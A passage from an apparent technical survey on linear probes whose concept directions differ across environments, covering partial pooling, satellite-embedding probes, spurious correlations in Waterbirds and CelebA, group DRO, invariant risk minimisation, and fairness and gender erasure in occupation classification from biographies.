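A logistic probe can use partial pooling by minimising

Σ_e L_e(w_0 + d_e) + κ·Σ_e ‖d_e‖²

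where L_e is the total loss over the examples from environment e. A very large κ forces the corrections to zero and gives the pooled probe, while κ = 0 gives separate probes. In between, environments with many examples can outweigh the penalty, and small ones stay close to w_0. Bi and colleagues describe a more general form in which the penalty can also make departures equal within groups or smooth over time. Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, in *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (2025), apply a hierarchical regression to a related problem, explaining which answers people or language models prefer in several domains.

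Partial pooling lowers the average error, but it can do worse than a separate probe in an unusual environment. Suppose an environment's true weight differs from w_0 by 3, or three standard deviations. With 25 examples, the partially pooled estimate has an expected squared error of 2.5, compared with 1 for a separate probe. This matters if the unusual environment is a small group of users, since its errors barely affect the average. As Bi and colleagues point out, partial pooling also does not remove confounding. If weapon names predict harm in every training environment, they become part of w_0, however accurately w_0 is estimated.

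### Which direction counts as shared

The split into w_0 and d_e is not unique without a convention, and the penalty above provides one. For given probes w_e, the sum of the squared corrections is smallest when w_0 is the average of these probes, and the corrections then sum to zero.

But the average depends on which environments we collect. In the two-axis example at the start, the best direction was (1, 2) in environment A and (1, −2) in environment B. Suppose we collect two environments like A and one like B. The average direction is then (1, 2/3), and its AUROC is 0.997 in the first two and 0.35 in the third. So in the third environment, the "shared" direction ranks a negative example above a positive one more often than not, even though we used that environment to compute it.

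Another rule requires every correction to be perpendicular to w_0. In the example, this gives w_0 = (1, 0), with an AUROC of 0.92 in all three environments, and adding more copies of A or B doesn't change it. This w_0 is the point nearest to zero on the line through the two directions. With equal noise on all axes, the rule makes the distance between the class means along w_0 the same in every environment. However, a single badly estimated environment can move w_0 a long way, whereas an average dilutes its influence.

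Neither rule shows that the model has a general representation of the concept. For the k unrelated truth domains above, both rules give the average of k orthogonal directions, which is nonzero and works to some extent in every domain. A clearly nonzero w_0 is therefore weak evidence for a unified representation. The same applies to CARE if it defines its invariant direction similarly.

The average dot product w_i·w_j between directions from different environments is more informative. If each direction is the sum of a common vector g and an unrelated environment-specific part, this average estimates ‖g‖². It is zero for the k unrelated domains, and independent estimation errors cancel on average, whereas they would shrink a cosine. The estimate is unreliable when the specific parts oppose each other. For A and B it is −3, although their shared direction has a squared length of 1.

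Under an identifiability theorem for concepts, n + 2 environments can be enough to recover n concepts, up to their order, scale and zero point. The theorem assumes that the data come from hidden variables z through an unknown, possibly nonlinear function that loses no information, and that each concept is a fixed weighted sum a_i·z. One environment contains the full range of data. In each of the others, some concepts are concentrated around particular values, with bell-shaped noise, and these concepts and values must differ enough between environments.

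The number n + 2 comes from the logarithm of the ratio between the probability density in a selected environment and that in the full data. Apart from a constant, this is a sum of terms of the form

−m_ei·(a_i·z − b_ei)²/2

where b_ei is the value of concept i that environment e favours and m_ei is the strength of the selection. Multiplying out each term gives a square, (a_i·z)², and a term proportional to a_i·z. There are only n different squares, so with n + 1 selected environments some combination of the log ratios cancels all of them and leaves a weighted sum of the concepts. Adding the environment with the full data gives n + 2.

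The theorem assumes that each concept's direction, a_i, is the same in every environment and that only the favoured values differ, so it has no counterpart to d_e. It also concerns complete probability distributions, which finite samples only approximate. It doesn't show whether the direction for harm changes between topics, or how to split w_e if it does.

### Using the probe in a new environment

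Suppose a company wants to use its probe on medical conversations but has no labelled prompts from medicine, so the correction for that environment is unknown. If medicine is like a random draw from the same population of environments as the training data, its correction is zero on average, and w_0 is the natural choice. In the numerical example, the expected squared error is then at least τ² = 1.

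Information about the new environment can improve on this. Bi and colleagues note that predictions for a new unit can use any measured characteristics that help explain how it differs from other units. If we know that all the statements in a new dataset contain a negation, the two-direction model of truth gives the right direction, t_G − t_P, without any new labels. For harmful prompts, topic or language might help, if we can learn from the training environments how the corrections depend on it.

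Unlabelled activations are less useful because they can show that the data have shifted, but not that the direction has reversed. In environment B, swapping the labels of the two classes leaves the distribution of activations unchanged, so the same activations are consistent with both a probe that works and one that gives reversed answers.

A handful of labelled examples is best used to check for a reversal and reset the threshold, which is a single number. Changing the direction takes more data. With the values in the table, an estimate from five examples in the new environment should get a weight of only 0.17, and it takes more than 25 examples for that weight to exceed the weight on w_0.

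Reducing the number of weights helps. *Project with Source, Probe with Target* (2023) first learns a set of orthogonal directions from the original data, then uses a small dataset from the new environment to find the best combination of them. Combining ten directions requires ten weights instead of several thousand. This works only if the new environment's direction lies close to the space spanned by those directions. For answer correctness, Azizian and colleagues found that a seventh task's direction lay partly outside the space spanned by the other six, so a combination of those six would miss some of the signal.

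One can predict how well w_0 will do by leaving out each training environment in turn. The spread of the results matters as much as their average. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 in every left-out environment is safer than one that scores 0.99 in nine of them and 0.3 in the tenth, although their averages are close.

### Probes at 500 places on a map

Satellite data offer far more environments than these experiments with language models. Google's AlphaEarth model represents each place in a given year as a vector of 64 numbers. Rahman, Barrett and Last (2026), in *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning*, used 12.1 million of these vectors from the continental United States, covering 2017 to 2023. They trained linear probes to predict six properties of a place, including precipitation, temperature and elevation. Because these properties are quantities,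 not classes, the probes were linear regressions, with a penalty on large weights.

They fitted the probes at three scales: the whole country, five regions, and the surroundings of 500 individual places. Each local probe used the 100 nearest neighbours of a place, which cover roughly 25 to 50 kilometres. The national probes fitted well, with an R² between 0.84 for precipitation and 0.98 for elevation. The local precipitation probes had a median R² of 0.93, partly because precipitation varies little over such short distances. But the local directions had little in common with the national ones:

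| Property | Cosine between local and national directions |
|---|---|
| precipitation | 0.14 |
| temperature | 0.21 |
| vegetation | 0.28 |
| elevation | 0.36 |
| two random directions | 0.10 |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that the direction for each property rotates from place to place. Some rotation seems likely, but the cosines probably exaggerate it, because each local probe fits 64 weights to only 100 examples. The national direction is nearly free of sampling noise. If the noise in a local direction has ten times the squared length of the true direction, its cosine with the national direction would be only about 0.30 even if the two true directions were identical.

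The high local R² doesn't rule this out. An ordinary regression with 64 weights and a constant, fitted to 100 points of pure noise, explains about 65% of their variance. The penalty lowers that figure, but we would still need the R² on held-out points to judge the local fits. The data cover seven years, so one could fit two precipitation probes for the same place in different years. Their cosine would show how much agreement is possible at this level of noise.

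Because the vectors within a neighbourhood vary mainly along about ten directions, the ordinary cosine may also understate how similar the probes' predictions are, as it did for Ying and colleagues' truth probes. Using the national probe to rank the places within each neighbourhood by precipitation would show more directly how much the rotation reduces its accuracy.

Where the rotation is real, correlated features may cause it. Precipitation changes with elevation in the mountains, but on a plain it may change with distance from the sea. A local probe can use whichever feature correlates with precipitation in its region, even if the model represents precipitation the same way everywhere. Rahman and colleagues mention a similar interpretation, in which local probes capture relationships that may not hold elsewhere.

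Rahman and colleagues fitted the three scales separately, but their data are well suited to partial pooling with two levels of correction:

w_place = w_0 + d_region + d_place

Each region contains many thousands of points, enough to estimate d_region precisely. The correction for a single place is estimated from only 100 points, so it would shrink strongly towards zero. A new place in a known region could use w_0 + d_region without any local labels, which is better than using w_0 alone if regions differ. The same structure would suit harmful prompts, with kinds of harm as the regions and individual datasets as the places.

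The study also tried to change a property of a place by moving its vector along a probe's direction and looking up the nearest real place. A step of one standard deviation changed the target property by only 0.007 standard deviations, compared with 0.073 for a step along a local direction of high variance. Rahman and colleagues attribute the small effect to the curvature of the space. The size of the step is probably another reason. They measured the standard deviation along the probe's direction, and probes often put large weights on axes where the data vary little. One standard deviation along such a direction is a very short step, so the nearest real place may be almost the same as before.

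Detecting a property and changing it generally require different directions, just as Fisher's direction differs from the difference of means when noise is uneven. Methods like CARE are meant to do both, but a shared direction that measures harm well in every environment may work poorly when added to the activations.

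## Photographs in which the background predicts the label

Unlike the correlation between rainfall and elevation in satellite data, the correlation between background and label in photographs is one that researchers can set, by cutting an object out of one picture and pasting it into another. The environments here are sets of images that differ in how the background, or some other attribute, correlates with the label.

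### Waterbirds and CelebA

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset so that the background usually predicts the label. Each bird is labeled as either a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. They pasted 95% of the waterbirds onto pictures of oceans or lakes and the same share of landbirds onto pictures of forests. The other 5% of each kind got the opposite background.

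| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| landbirds on water | 184 |
| waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| waterbirds on land | 56 |

A classifier that uses only the background is right on 4,555 of these 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong on every bird in the two mismatched groups. Misclassifying every waterbird on land, and no other images, lowers average accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst. In their test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so that the rare groups contain enough images for a reliable estimate. They calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

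They used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, in a similar way. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Gender is a weaker cue here than the background is in Waterbirds, because most of the women aren't blond either. But about a quarter of the women are blond, compared with about 2% of the men, so a classifier can raise its average accuracy by using stronger evidence of blond hair to label a man blond than to label a woman blond.

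### A probe that is right 90% of the time

The two-axis example from the start of the report fits Waterbirds well if the first axis encodes the bird and the second encodes the background. Environment A then contains the images whose background matches the bird, and waterbirds there have a mean of (1, 2). Environment B contains the mismatched images, and the waterbird mean is (1, −2). In each environment, the landbird mean is the negative of the waterbird mean.

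Suppose that 90% of the training data come from A. The difference of means points along

0.9·(1, 2) + 0.1·(1, −2) = (1, 1.6)

In A, the class means are 4.2/√3.56 ≈ 2.23 standard deviations from the threshold, which gives an accuracy of Φ(2.23) = 98.7%. In B, they are 2.2/√3.56 ≈ 1.17 standard deviations away on the wrong side, so accuracy is 12.2%. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't change the direction.

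| Probe | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall, with 90% from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| pooled, (1, 1.6) | 98.7% | 12.2% | 90.0% |
| shared, (1, 0) | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| separate, environment known | 98.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| separate, environment mistaken | 9.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |

Anyone who chooses between the first two probes by average accuracy will choose the pooled one, even though it is almost always wrong in B. The shared direction has the higher average only if A makes up less than about 83% of the images the probe is used on.

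Separate directions appear to work best, but using them requires knowing which environment each image comes from. If we mistake the environment for a share m of the images, the accuracy of separate directions is 0.987 − 0.897m, which falls below 84.1% once m exceeds about 16%. Partial pooling also requires knowing the environment, since it too uses a different direction in each one.

In Waterbirds, the requirement to know an image's subset gives away the label. An image belongs to B when the bird doesn't match its background, so anyone who knows the subset and can see the background also knows the label. The environment we can realistically observe is the background. With the background as the environment, the difference between the classes is (2, 0) in every environment and only the threshold changes, as with a topic that shifts harmful and harmless prompts alike.

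The threshold differs because, with 90% of the images matched, a bird on water is nine times as likely to be a waterbird as a landbird. If we know the background, we get the highest average accuracy by moving the threshold on the first axis by ln(9)/2 ≈ 1.1 in favour of the matching bird. Overall accuracy is then 93.0%, with 98.2% in A and 46.1% in B. The pooled direction is therefore only part of the reason for low accuracy on mismatched birds. Even the classifier with the best possible average accuracy gets more than half of them wrong, so improving the worst group requires a different objective.

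### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues adapted to large neural networks, minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over θ: max_g L_g(θ)

Here θ denotes the classifier's weights and L_g the average loss in group g. In the example, this objective leads to the shared direction, (1, 0), however rare B is, because tilting the probe towards either environment lowers accuracy in the other, and the objective depends only on the worse of the two.

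Sagawa and colleagues optimise it by giving every group a weight and repeating two steps. First, they multiply a group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with its current loss, then rescale the weights to sum to one. Second, they update the classifier, with each example counting in proportion to its group's weight. They need to know each image's group to train the classifier, but not to use it.

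Group DRO made little difference at first. Sagawa and colleagues trained all the layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network this large can fit every training image. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, including the worst, so there is almost no loss left for group DRO to reduce. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% with or without group DRO.

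Group DRO did better than ordinary training once a much stronger penalty on large weights kept the network from fitting every training example. Ordinary training then fit the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 21.3%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO. The network still overfit small groups more. Accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on test images than on training images in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, partly corrects for this. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

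The method can still help when it is given only a rough guess at the groups. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA by replacing gender with whether the person wears lipstick and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training. The gain over ordinary training was large, though lipstick is a close stand-in for gender.

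### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, whereas a probe leaves it unchanged. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, showed that a probe is enough on these datasets. They first trained networks normally on Waterbirds and tested them on birds against a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the normal test images. Even a network trained without mismatched birds scored 94% on the grey background, but only 38.4% on the normal images. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but their last layer gave the background too much weight.

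The last layer of such a network is a linear classifier on the activations before it, which makes it a probe. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, deep feature reweighting, replaces it:

1. Train the network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. From separate data, draw a random subset with equally many images from each group.
4. Train a logistic regression on the activations for this subset, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.
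5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with different subsets and average the weights.

Balancing the groups removes the correlation between bird and background, so in the example the result is the shared direction. There are few balanced images relative to the number of activations, so the penalty helps by setting the weights of many irrelevant activations to zero.

The next table compares worst-group and average accuracy. The first three rows are from Sagawa and colleagues' final comparison, and the last two are from Kirichenko and colleagues.

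| Method | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 63.7% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 94.9% |
| drawing from all groups equally often | 88.0% | 95.1% | 83.3% | 92.9% |
| group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| ordinary training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| new last layer | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Every method that helps the worst group lowers average accuracy by two to four points, which is expected because the model gives less weight to a cue that is usually right. The new last layer's small advantage over group DRO on Waterbirds doesn't mean much, because Kirichenko and colleagues trained it on the dataset's validation images, where mismatched birds are far more common than in the training set, while Sagawa and colleagues used those images only to choose settings. Still, it's striking that a logistic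 regression on frozen activations comes this close to retraining the whole network.

The method can only reweight what the network has learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pairs of pictures, one above the other. The upper picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to tell apart, and the lower one determined the label. When the two always agreed in training, the networks used only the upper digit and got every mismatched pair in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still identify the lower picture when it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but was much less successful when it showed a car or a truck, which is harder to learn. Standard networks also tend to classify objects by texture rather than shape. When texture and shape disagreed, a network trained on ImageNet followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Training a new last layer on images with altered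 textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

A balanced set also has to be collected. Project and Probe, the method from *Project with Source, Probe with Target* by Chen and colleagues, needs just a few labelled images from the new environment because it only has to combine orthogonal directions learned from the original data. In the example, the first direction would be the pooled one, (1, 1.6). That direction alone reaches at most 87.8% accuracy in B, with its sign reversed. Together with a second, orthogonal direction, (1.6, −1), it spans the plane, and the right combination of the two reaches 98.7%. Kirichenko and colleagues aim for a probe that works on every background, while Chen and colleagues fit one to the new environment.

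### Searching for a predictor that stays the same

Group DRO protects only against changes in the mix of the training groups. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with pictures of cows. In one country, 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in another, 90% do. Green is a good sign of a cow in both, so a classifier that relies on it can do well even in the country where it does worse, but it will fail on a cow at the beach. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the difference between 80% and 90% is informative, because a feature whose relation to the label varies between environments is probably not part of the concept.

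Their method, invariant risk minimisation or IRM, looks for a representation Φ of the input on which one classifier w is the best possible in every training environment at once:

minimise Σ_e L_e(w∘Φ), where w minimises L_e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

In the two-axis example, if Φ keeps both axes, the best logistic weights are (2, 4) in environment A and (2, −4) in environment B, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the first axis, the best weight is 2 in both environments and the condition holds. A Φ that discards everything would also meet the condition, but the loss rules it out.

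Solving this directly is hard, because checking the condition means training a classifier in every environment for each candidate Φ. In the practical version, Φ outputs the score itself, and the condition becomes a penalty:

minimise Σ_e [L_e(Φ) + λ·(dL_e(s·Φ)/ds at s = 1)²]

The derivative measures whether multiplying all scores by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in environment e. With the pooled direction, larger scores would lower the loss in A, where the probe is nearly always right, and smaller scores would lower it in B, where the probe is nearly always wrong. The penalty is therefore high. A large λ pushes training towards scores that such rescaling would not improve in any environment.

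Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM often fails. They assume that, within each class, some features have the same bell-shaped distribution in every environment, while the means of the others, the environmental features, vary between environments. This is the structure of A and B, extended to any number of axes. If the activations are a linear function of these features, IRM with a linear Φ finds the right predictor when there are more training environments than environmental dimensions. With too few environments, its solution relies on environmental features.

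Suppose the noise is equal on all axes. A direction v then passes IRM's test if it separates the class means by the same distance in every environment. With E environments, this condition gives E − 1 linear equations in v's weights on the environmental features. If there are at least E of these weights, the equations have a nonzero solution, so some mixture of environmental features looks perfectly stable across the training data.

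Suppose there is a third axis. The mean for waterbirds is (1, 2, 3) in the first training environment and (1, −2, 1) in the second, with landbirds at the opposite points. The direction (0, −1, 2) ignores the bird, but it gives waterbirds a mean score of 4 in both environments. Its accuracy is 96.3% in each, compared with 84.1% for the first axis, so IRM would select this spurious direction. In a new environment where the waterbird mean is (1, 2, −1), the mean score is −4 and accuracy drops to 3.7%. Including this environment in training would have ruled the direction out, since three environments are enough for two environmental dimensions.

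This is a problem for language-model probes. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets, which is unusually many, but activations with thousands of dimensions could easily carry more than 41 features that vary between datasets. For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a predictor can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and match the right predictor on nearly all training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one in environments that are different enough. They don't show that training would find such a predictor. The linear result is harder to dismiss because it applies to the best solution, even with unlimited data.

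### Random backgrounds behind familiar objects

More recent work on frozen networks suggests that ordinary probes depend heavily on backgrounds even when nobody has built a correlation into the data. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, whose horse probe appears at the start of this report, also replaced the backgrounds of their test images with random pictures that don't contain the object. They compared accuracy with and without this change for several kinds of probe, averaged over the 148 objects, on a task where guessing gives 50%.

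| Probe | Original images | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| logistic | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% |
| trained to locate the object | 63.3% | 59.0% |
| logistic, same weights at every position | 84.8% | 57.1% |
| trained to locate the object, same weights at every position | 72.8% | 60.7% |

The probes in the third and fifth rows learn from outlines of the objects, so they predict which parts of an image belong to a car, for example, rather than whether the image contains one. This made them less accurate on ordinary photographs and somewhat more accurate on altered ones. Maps of where the logistic probes got their evidence are consistent with the scores. For cars, the maps highlighted wheels and stretches of road. For buildings, they often highlighted just an upper corner of the image, perhaps because sky there indicates that the picture was taken outdoors.

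The probes may not be responsible for all of the fall from 83% to 55%. Objects in the study could cover as little as 1% of the image, and a random background adds objects of its own. The network may represent a small object in an unfamiliar scene too weakly for any linear probe to detect. Training new probes on images with random backgrounds would settle this. If they did well, the information is in the activations and the ordinary probes used the wrong direction. Kirichenko and colleagues' results favour that explanation for birds, but their networks had been trained to recognise the birds, while the network here had not been trained on the probes' labels.

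Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of training images per class from 10 to 250. The logistic probes became more accurate with more images, but the difference of means did not. Their explanation, which also fits Liu and colleagues' results, is that a few exceptions barely change a mean, but a logistic probe can adjust to them.

### Three dots, three fingers and the digit 3

In Waterbirds, the birds look the same on either background. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) instead studies concepts whose appearance changes completely. For example, a photograph of three raised fingers looks almost nothing like a handwritten 3. The paper tests 46 frozen image networks on ten concepts, including the change from two to three in pictures of dots, fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres.

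For each type of image, they paired every picture of two with a similar picture of three and subtracted the first picture's activation from the second's. The average of these differences is the concept direction. It doesn't depend on the pairing, because each picture is used exactly once, so the average always equals the difference between the two class means. They then measured the mean cosine between this direction and the individual differences from the same type of image or from another.

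Within a single type of image, the cosine was higher than for random pairs of pictures in 99.1% of all tests. Between types it was higher in only 52.2%, with large variations:

| Concept | Share of tests in which the direction carried over |
|---|---|
| dog to horse | 99.3% |
| young to old | 94.6% |
| clean to dirty | 51.8% |
| two to three | 46.9% |
| dry to wet | 18.3% |

The concepts at the top keep their visual cues. A horse has the same shape in a photograph and a sketch, and old skin is wrinkled on a face or a hand. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, though, because they depend on the number of images. Dry and wet had 30 images per class for each type, while dogs and horses had about 150, and a larger sample makes it possible to detect a smaller cosine.

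The raw cosines also understate how similar the directions are, because individual differences between two pictures contain a great deal besides the concept. We can correct for this by dividing the cosine between two types by the cosine within the type on which it was measured. The noise in the individual differences cancels, which leaves roughly the cosine between the two concept directions. For the change from two to three, this gives:

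| Network and its training | Dots and spheres | Fingers and digits |
|---|---|---|
| vision transformer, on labelled images | 0.1 | not detected |
| MAE, on filling in hidden parts of images | 0.5 | not detected |
| CLIP, on matching images with captions | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| SigLIP, on matching images with captions | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Wherever both cosines were detectable, dividing in the other direction gives nearly the same values, which suggests that the correction works. In each of the two networks trained with captions, even fingers and digits share a direction. Captions are a plausible reason, because the word "three" can accompany either kind of picture and nothing in the pixels connects them. MAE is trained without text, and its direction carries over only between dots and spheres. Total area, a simpler feature, could explain that result, since three objects usually cover more of the image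 than two. Pictures with constant total area would show whether any of these networks represents the number of dots separately from their area.

Sonthalia and colleagues also found that networks with more consistent directions within each type of image tend to have more consistent directions between types. They take this as a sign that representations converge on abstract concepts as models improve. Part of the correlation follows from the measure itself, because the cosine between types is roughly the cosine within a type multiplied by the similarity of the two types' underlying directions, so less noise raises both cosines. But the similarities corrected for noise also differ a lot between networks, from 0.1 to 0.7 for dots and spheres, which noise can't explain.

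As a final test, they used the direction from one type of image to classify another, after resetting the threshold with five labelled images per class. Networks with more consistent directions between types gave more accurate probes. For two and three, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.77, meaning that about 88% of pairs of networks were in the same order for consistency and accuracy. Because they reset the threshold, the differences in accuracy come mainly from the direction.

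## Occupations from biographies: fairness when directions differ between groups

Recruiting software may have to infer people's occupations from their online biographies, and gender can mislead it much as the background misleads a bird classifier. If most people in an occupation are men, "he" becomes evidence for that occupation. To measure this effect, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 English biographies from the web for *Bias in Bios*, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). Each biography's opening sentence, such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse", supplies the label, and a classifier has to predict the occupation from the rest of the text. The two environments are women's and men's biographies. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and acknowledge that two categories leave out people who fit neither.

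For each occupation, they computed the true-positive rate, the share of people in that occupation whom the classifier assigns to it, separately for women and men, then subtracted the men's rate from the women's. They did this for three classifiers: a logistic regression on the words present, another on averaged word vectors, and a recurrent neural network. The gap correlated with the share of women in the occupation at 0.82 to 0.86, so the classifiers tended to miss women more often in male-dominated occupations and men more often in female-dominated ones.

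De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names and words such as "she" and "Mr". Overall accuracy hardly changed and the gaps shrank, but the correlations were still 0.71 to 0.74. The researchers compare this to an orchestra audition behind a curtain, where the sound of a candidate's shoes can still give away their gender.

Such gaps can make an existing imbalance worse. Suppose women make up 15% of an occupation, and the classifier recognises 55% of them but 70% of the men. The share of women among the people it correctly identifies is then

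0.15·0.55 / (0.15·0.55 + 0.85·0.70) = 12.2%

A recruiter who contacts only these people reaches fewer women than the occupation contains.

### Three criteria that conflict

Equal true-positive rates are only one definition of fairness. Demographic parity requires the classifier to assign an occupation to the same share of women as of men. Equalised odds requires women and men to have the same true-positive rate and the same false-positive rate, which is the share of people outside the occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. Equal precision requires that the share of people assigned to the occupation who actually belong to it be the same for women and men.

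Let π be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the occupation, and write TPR and FPR for the two rates. Then

share assigned = FPR + π·(TPR − FPR)

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

Both depend on π, so equal error rates don't produce equal results in groups with different base rates:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| true-positive rate | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| false-positive rate | 0.1 | 0.1 |
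| share assigned | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| precision | 0.89 | 0.47 |

In the group with the lower base rate, more than half of the people assigned to the occupation don't have it. Raising precision for this group to 0.89 while keeping the true-positive rate at 0.8 would require a false-positive rate of 0.011, a ninth of the other group's, which would violate equalised odds. When base rates differ, a classifier can satisfy both equalised odds and equal precision only if it produces no false positives or no true positives.

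Demographic parity is even harder to combine with equalised odds. If both groups have the same error rates, the shares assigned the occupation differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. When base rates differ, parity therefore requires TPR = FPR, which means the prediction carries no information about the occupation. Parity and equal precision can hold together, but then the error rates differ. If the classifier assigns the occupation to 10% of each group with a precision of 0.8, its true-positive rate is 0.16 in the group with a base rate of 0.5 and 0.8 in the group with a base rate of 0.1.

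A perfect classifier satisfies equalised odds and equal precision but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ. Parity is therefore an odd requirement for a system that only states someone's current occupation. It makes more sense when the labels reflect past discrimination, for example if they record whom a company hired. De-Arteaga and colleagues chose true-positive rates because these determine whether a classifier makes existing imbalances worse.

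### One direction with and without gender

A pooled probe can produce unequal errors even if the occupation has the same direction in both groups. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and half of the men but a tenth of the women are surgeons. The first coordinate of the activations has a mean of 1 for surgeons and −1 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The second coordinate is exactly 1 for men and −1 for women.

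A logistic probe trained on everyone learns weights of about (2, 1.1). It uses gender because the odds of being a surgeon are nine times as high for a man as for a woman. It therefore requires stronger evidence to classify a woman's biography as a surgeon's, as with a blond man in CelebA or a mismatched bird in Waterbirds.

The next table compares this probe with one that uses only the first axis and one trained after LEACE equalizes the mean activations of men and women. Each probe uses the single threshold that maximizes its overall accuracy.

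| Probe | Male surgeons found | Female surgeons found | Men assigned | Women assigned | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained on everyone | 84% | 46% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| first axis only | 72% | 72% | 40% | 14% | 86% |
| after erasing gender | 54% | 81% | 28% | 20% | 81% |

Erasing gender brings the shares of men and women classified as surgeons closer together, but it reverses the gap in true-positive rates. Far more of the men are surgeons, so their average score can match the women's only if the probe scores men lower than equally qualified women. The probe's weights end up proportional to (1, −0.4).

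So erasing gender in this way moves a classifier towards demographic parity, not equalised odds. To move it towards equalised odds, one could estimate the erasure on a sample with the same proportion of women in every occupation. The mean activations of men and women would then differ only on the second axis, and LEACE would leave the first axis intact.

### The erasure method changes the conclusion

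Real activations have many more dimensions than the example, so erasing gender may reduce accuracy less. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) measured the loss of accuracy on these biographies, using one activation vector per biography from BERT, an older language model. They estimated a gender subspace on the training set, trained probes on a separate development set and scored them on a third set. Earlier work on erasure often used the same data to estimate the subspace and train the probes, which can hide a failure to generalise.

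The framework measures how well probes can predict gender and profession inside the subspace and outside it. On the full activations, probes predicted gender with 99.1% accuracy, compared with 53.5% for always guessing the more common gender. They predicted profession with 74.7% accuracy.

| Method for finding the gender subspace | Gender accuracy inside | Gender accuracy outside | Profession errors outside |
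|---|---|---|---|
| random direction | 60.3% | 99.1% | 25.3% |
| logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 25.5% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 26.5% |
| span of the two mean activations | 99.2% | 58.2% | 30.5% |

The LEACE result suggests that a single direction contains most of the gender information a linear probe can use. Logistic regression alone might suggest instead that the model encodes gender redundantly across the whole space. The results differ because deleting a probe's direction usually leaves much of the difference between the class means, which is also why INLP finds many "truth directions". Removing the span of the two mean activations erases gender about as well as LEACE, but adds four percentage points to the profession errors, perhaps because it deletes two dimensions instead of one.

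Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a concept may have no unique subspace, and that researchers who find one should test what information about the concept remains outside it. This matters for claims about angles between concepts, since two equally accurate subspaces for gender can lie at different angles to the subspace for profession.

They also found that a probe could predict gender with 86.5% accuracy from the subspace that logistic regression uses for profession. Some of this accuracy is unavoidable because a person's occupation is evidence of their gender, but the result shows why deleting pronouns from the biographies isn't enough to hide gender.

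LEACE guarantees complete linear erasure only on the data used to estimate it. On new biographies, probes still predicted gender about five percentage points more accurately than guessing. After the researchers trained BERT itself to predict professions, gender accuracy was 68.5%. They measured what probes can predict, not the gap in true-positive rates between women and men, so their results don't show whether erasure made the errors more equal, which it did not do in the surgeon example.

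### FairSplit's fair and sensitive spaces

A network can be trained to keep an attribute separate, as an alternative to erasing it from the activations after training. *FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on faces and tabular data. The method divides the coordinates of the last layer into two sets. The classifier uses only the coordinates in the "Fair Space", while the "Sensitive Space" collects information about an attribute such as gender.

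The method assigns coordinate j by comparing how much it varies within each target class, V_class, with how much it varies within each gender, V_gender:

b_j = V_gender / (V_class + V_gender)

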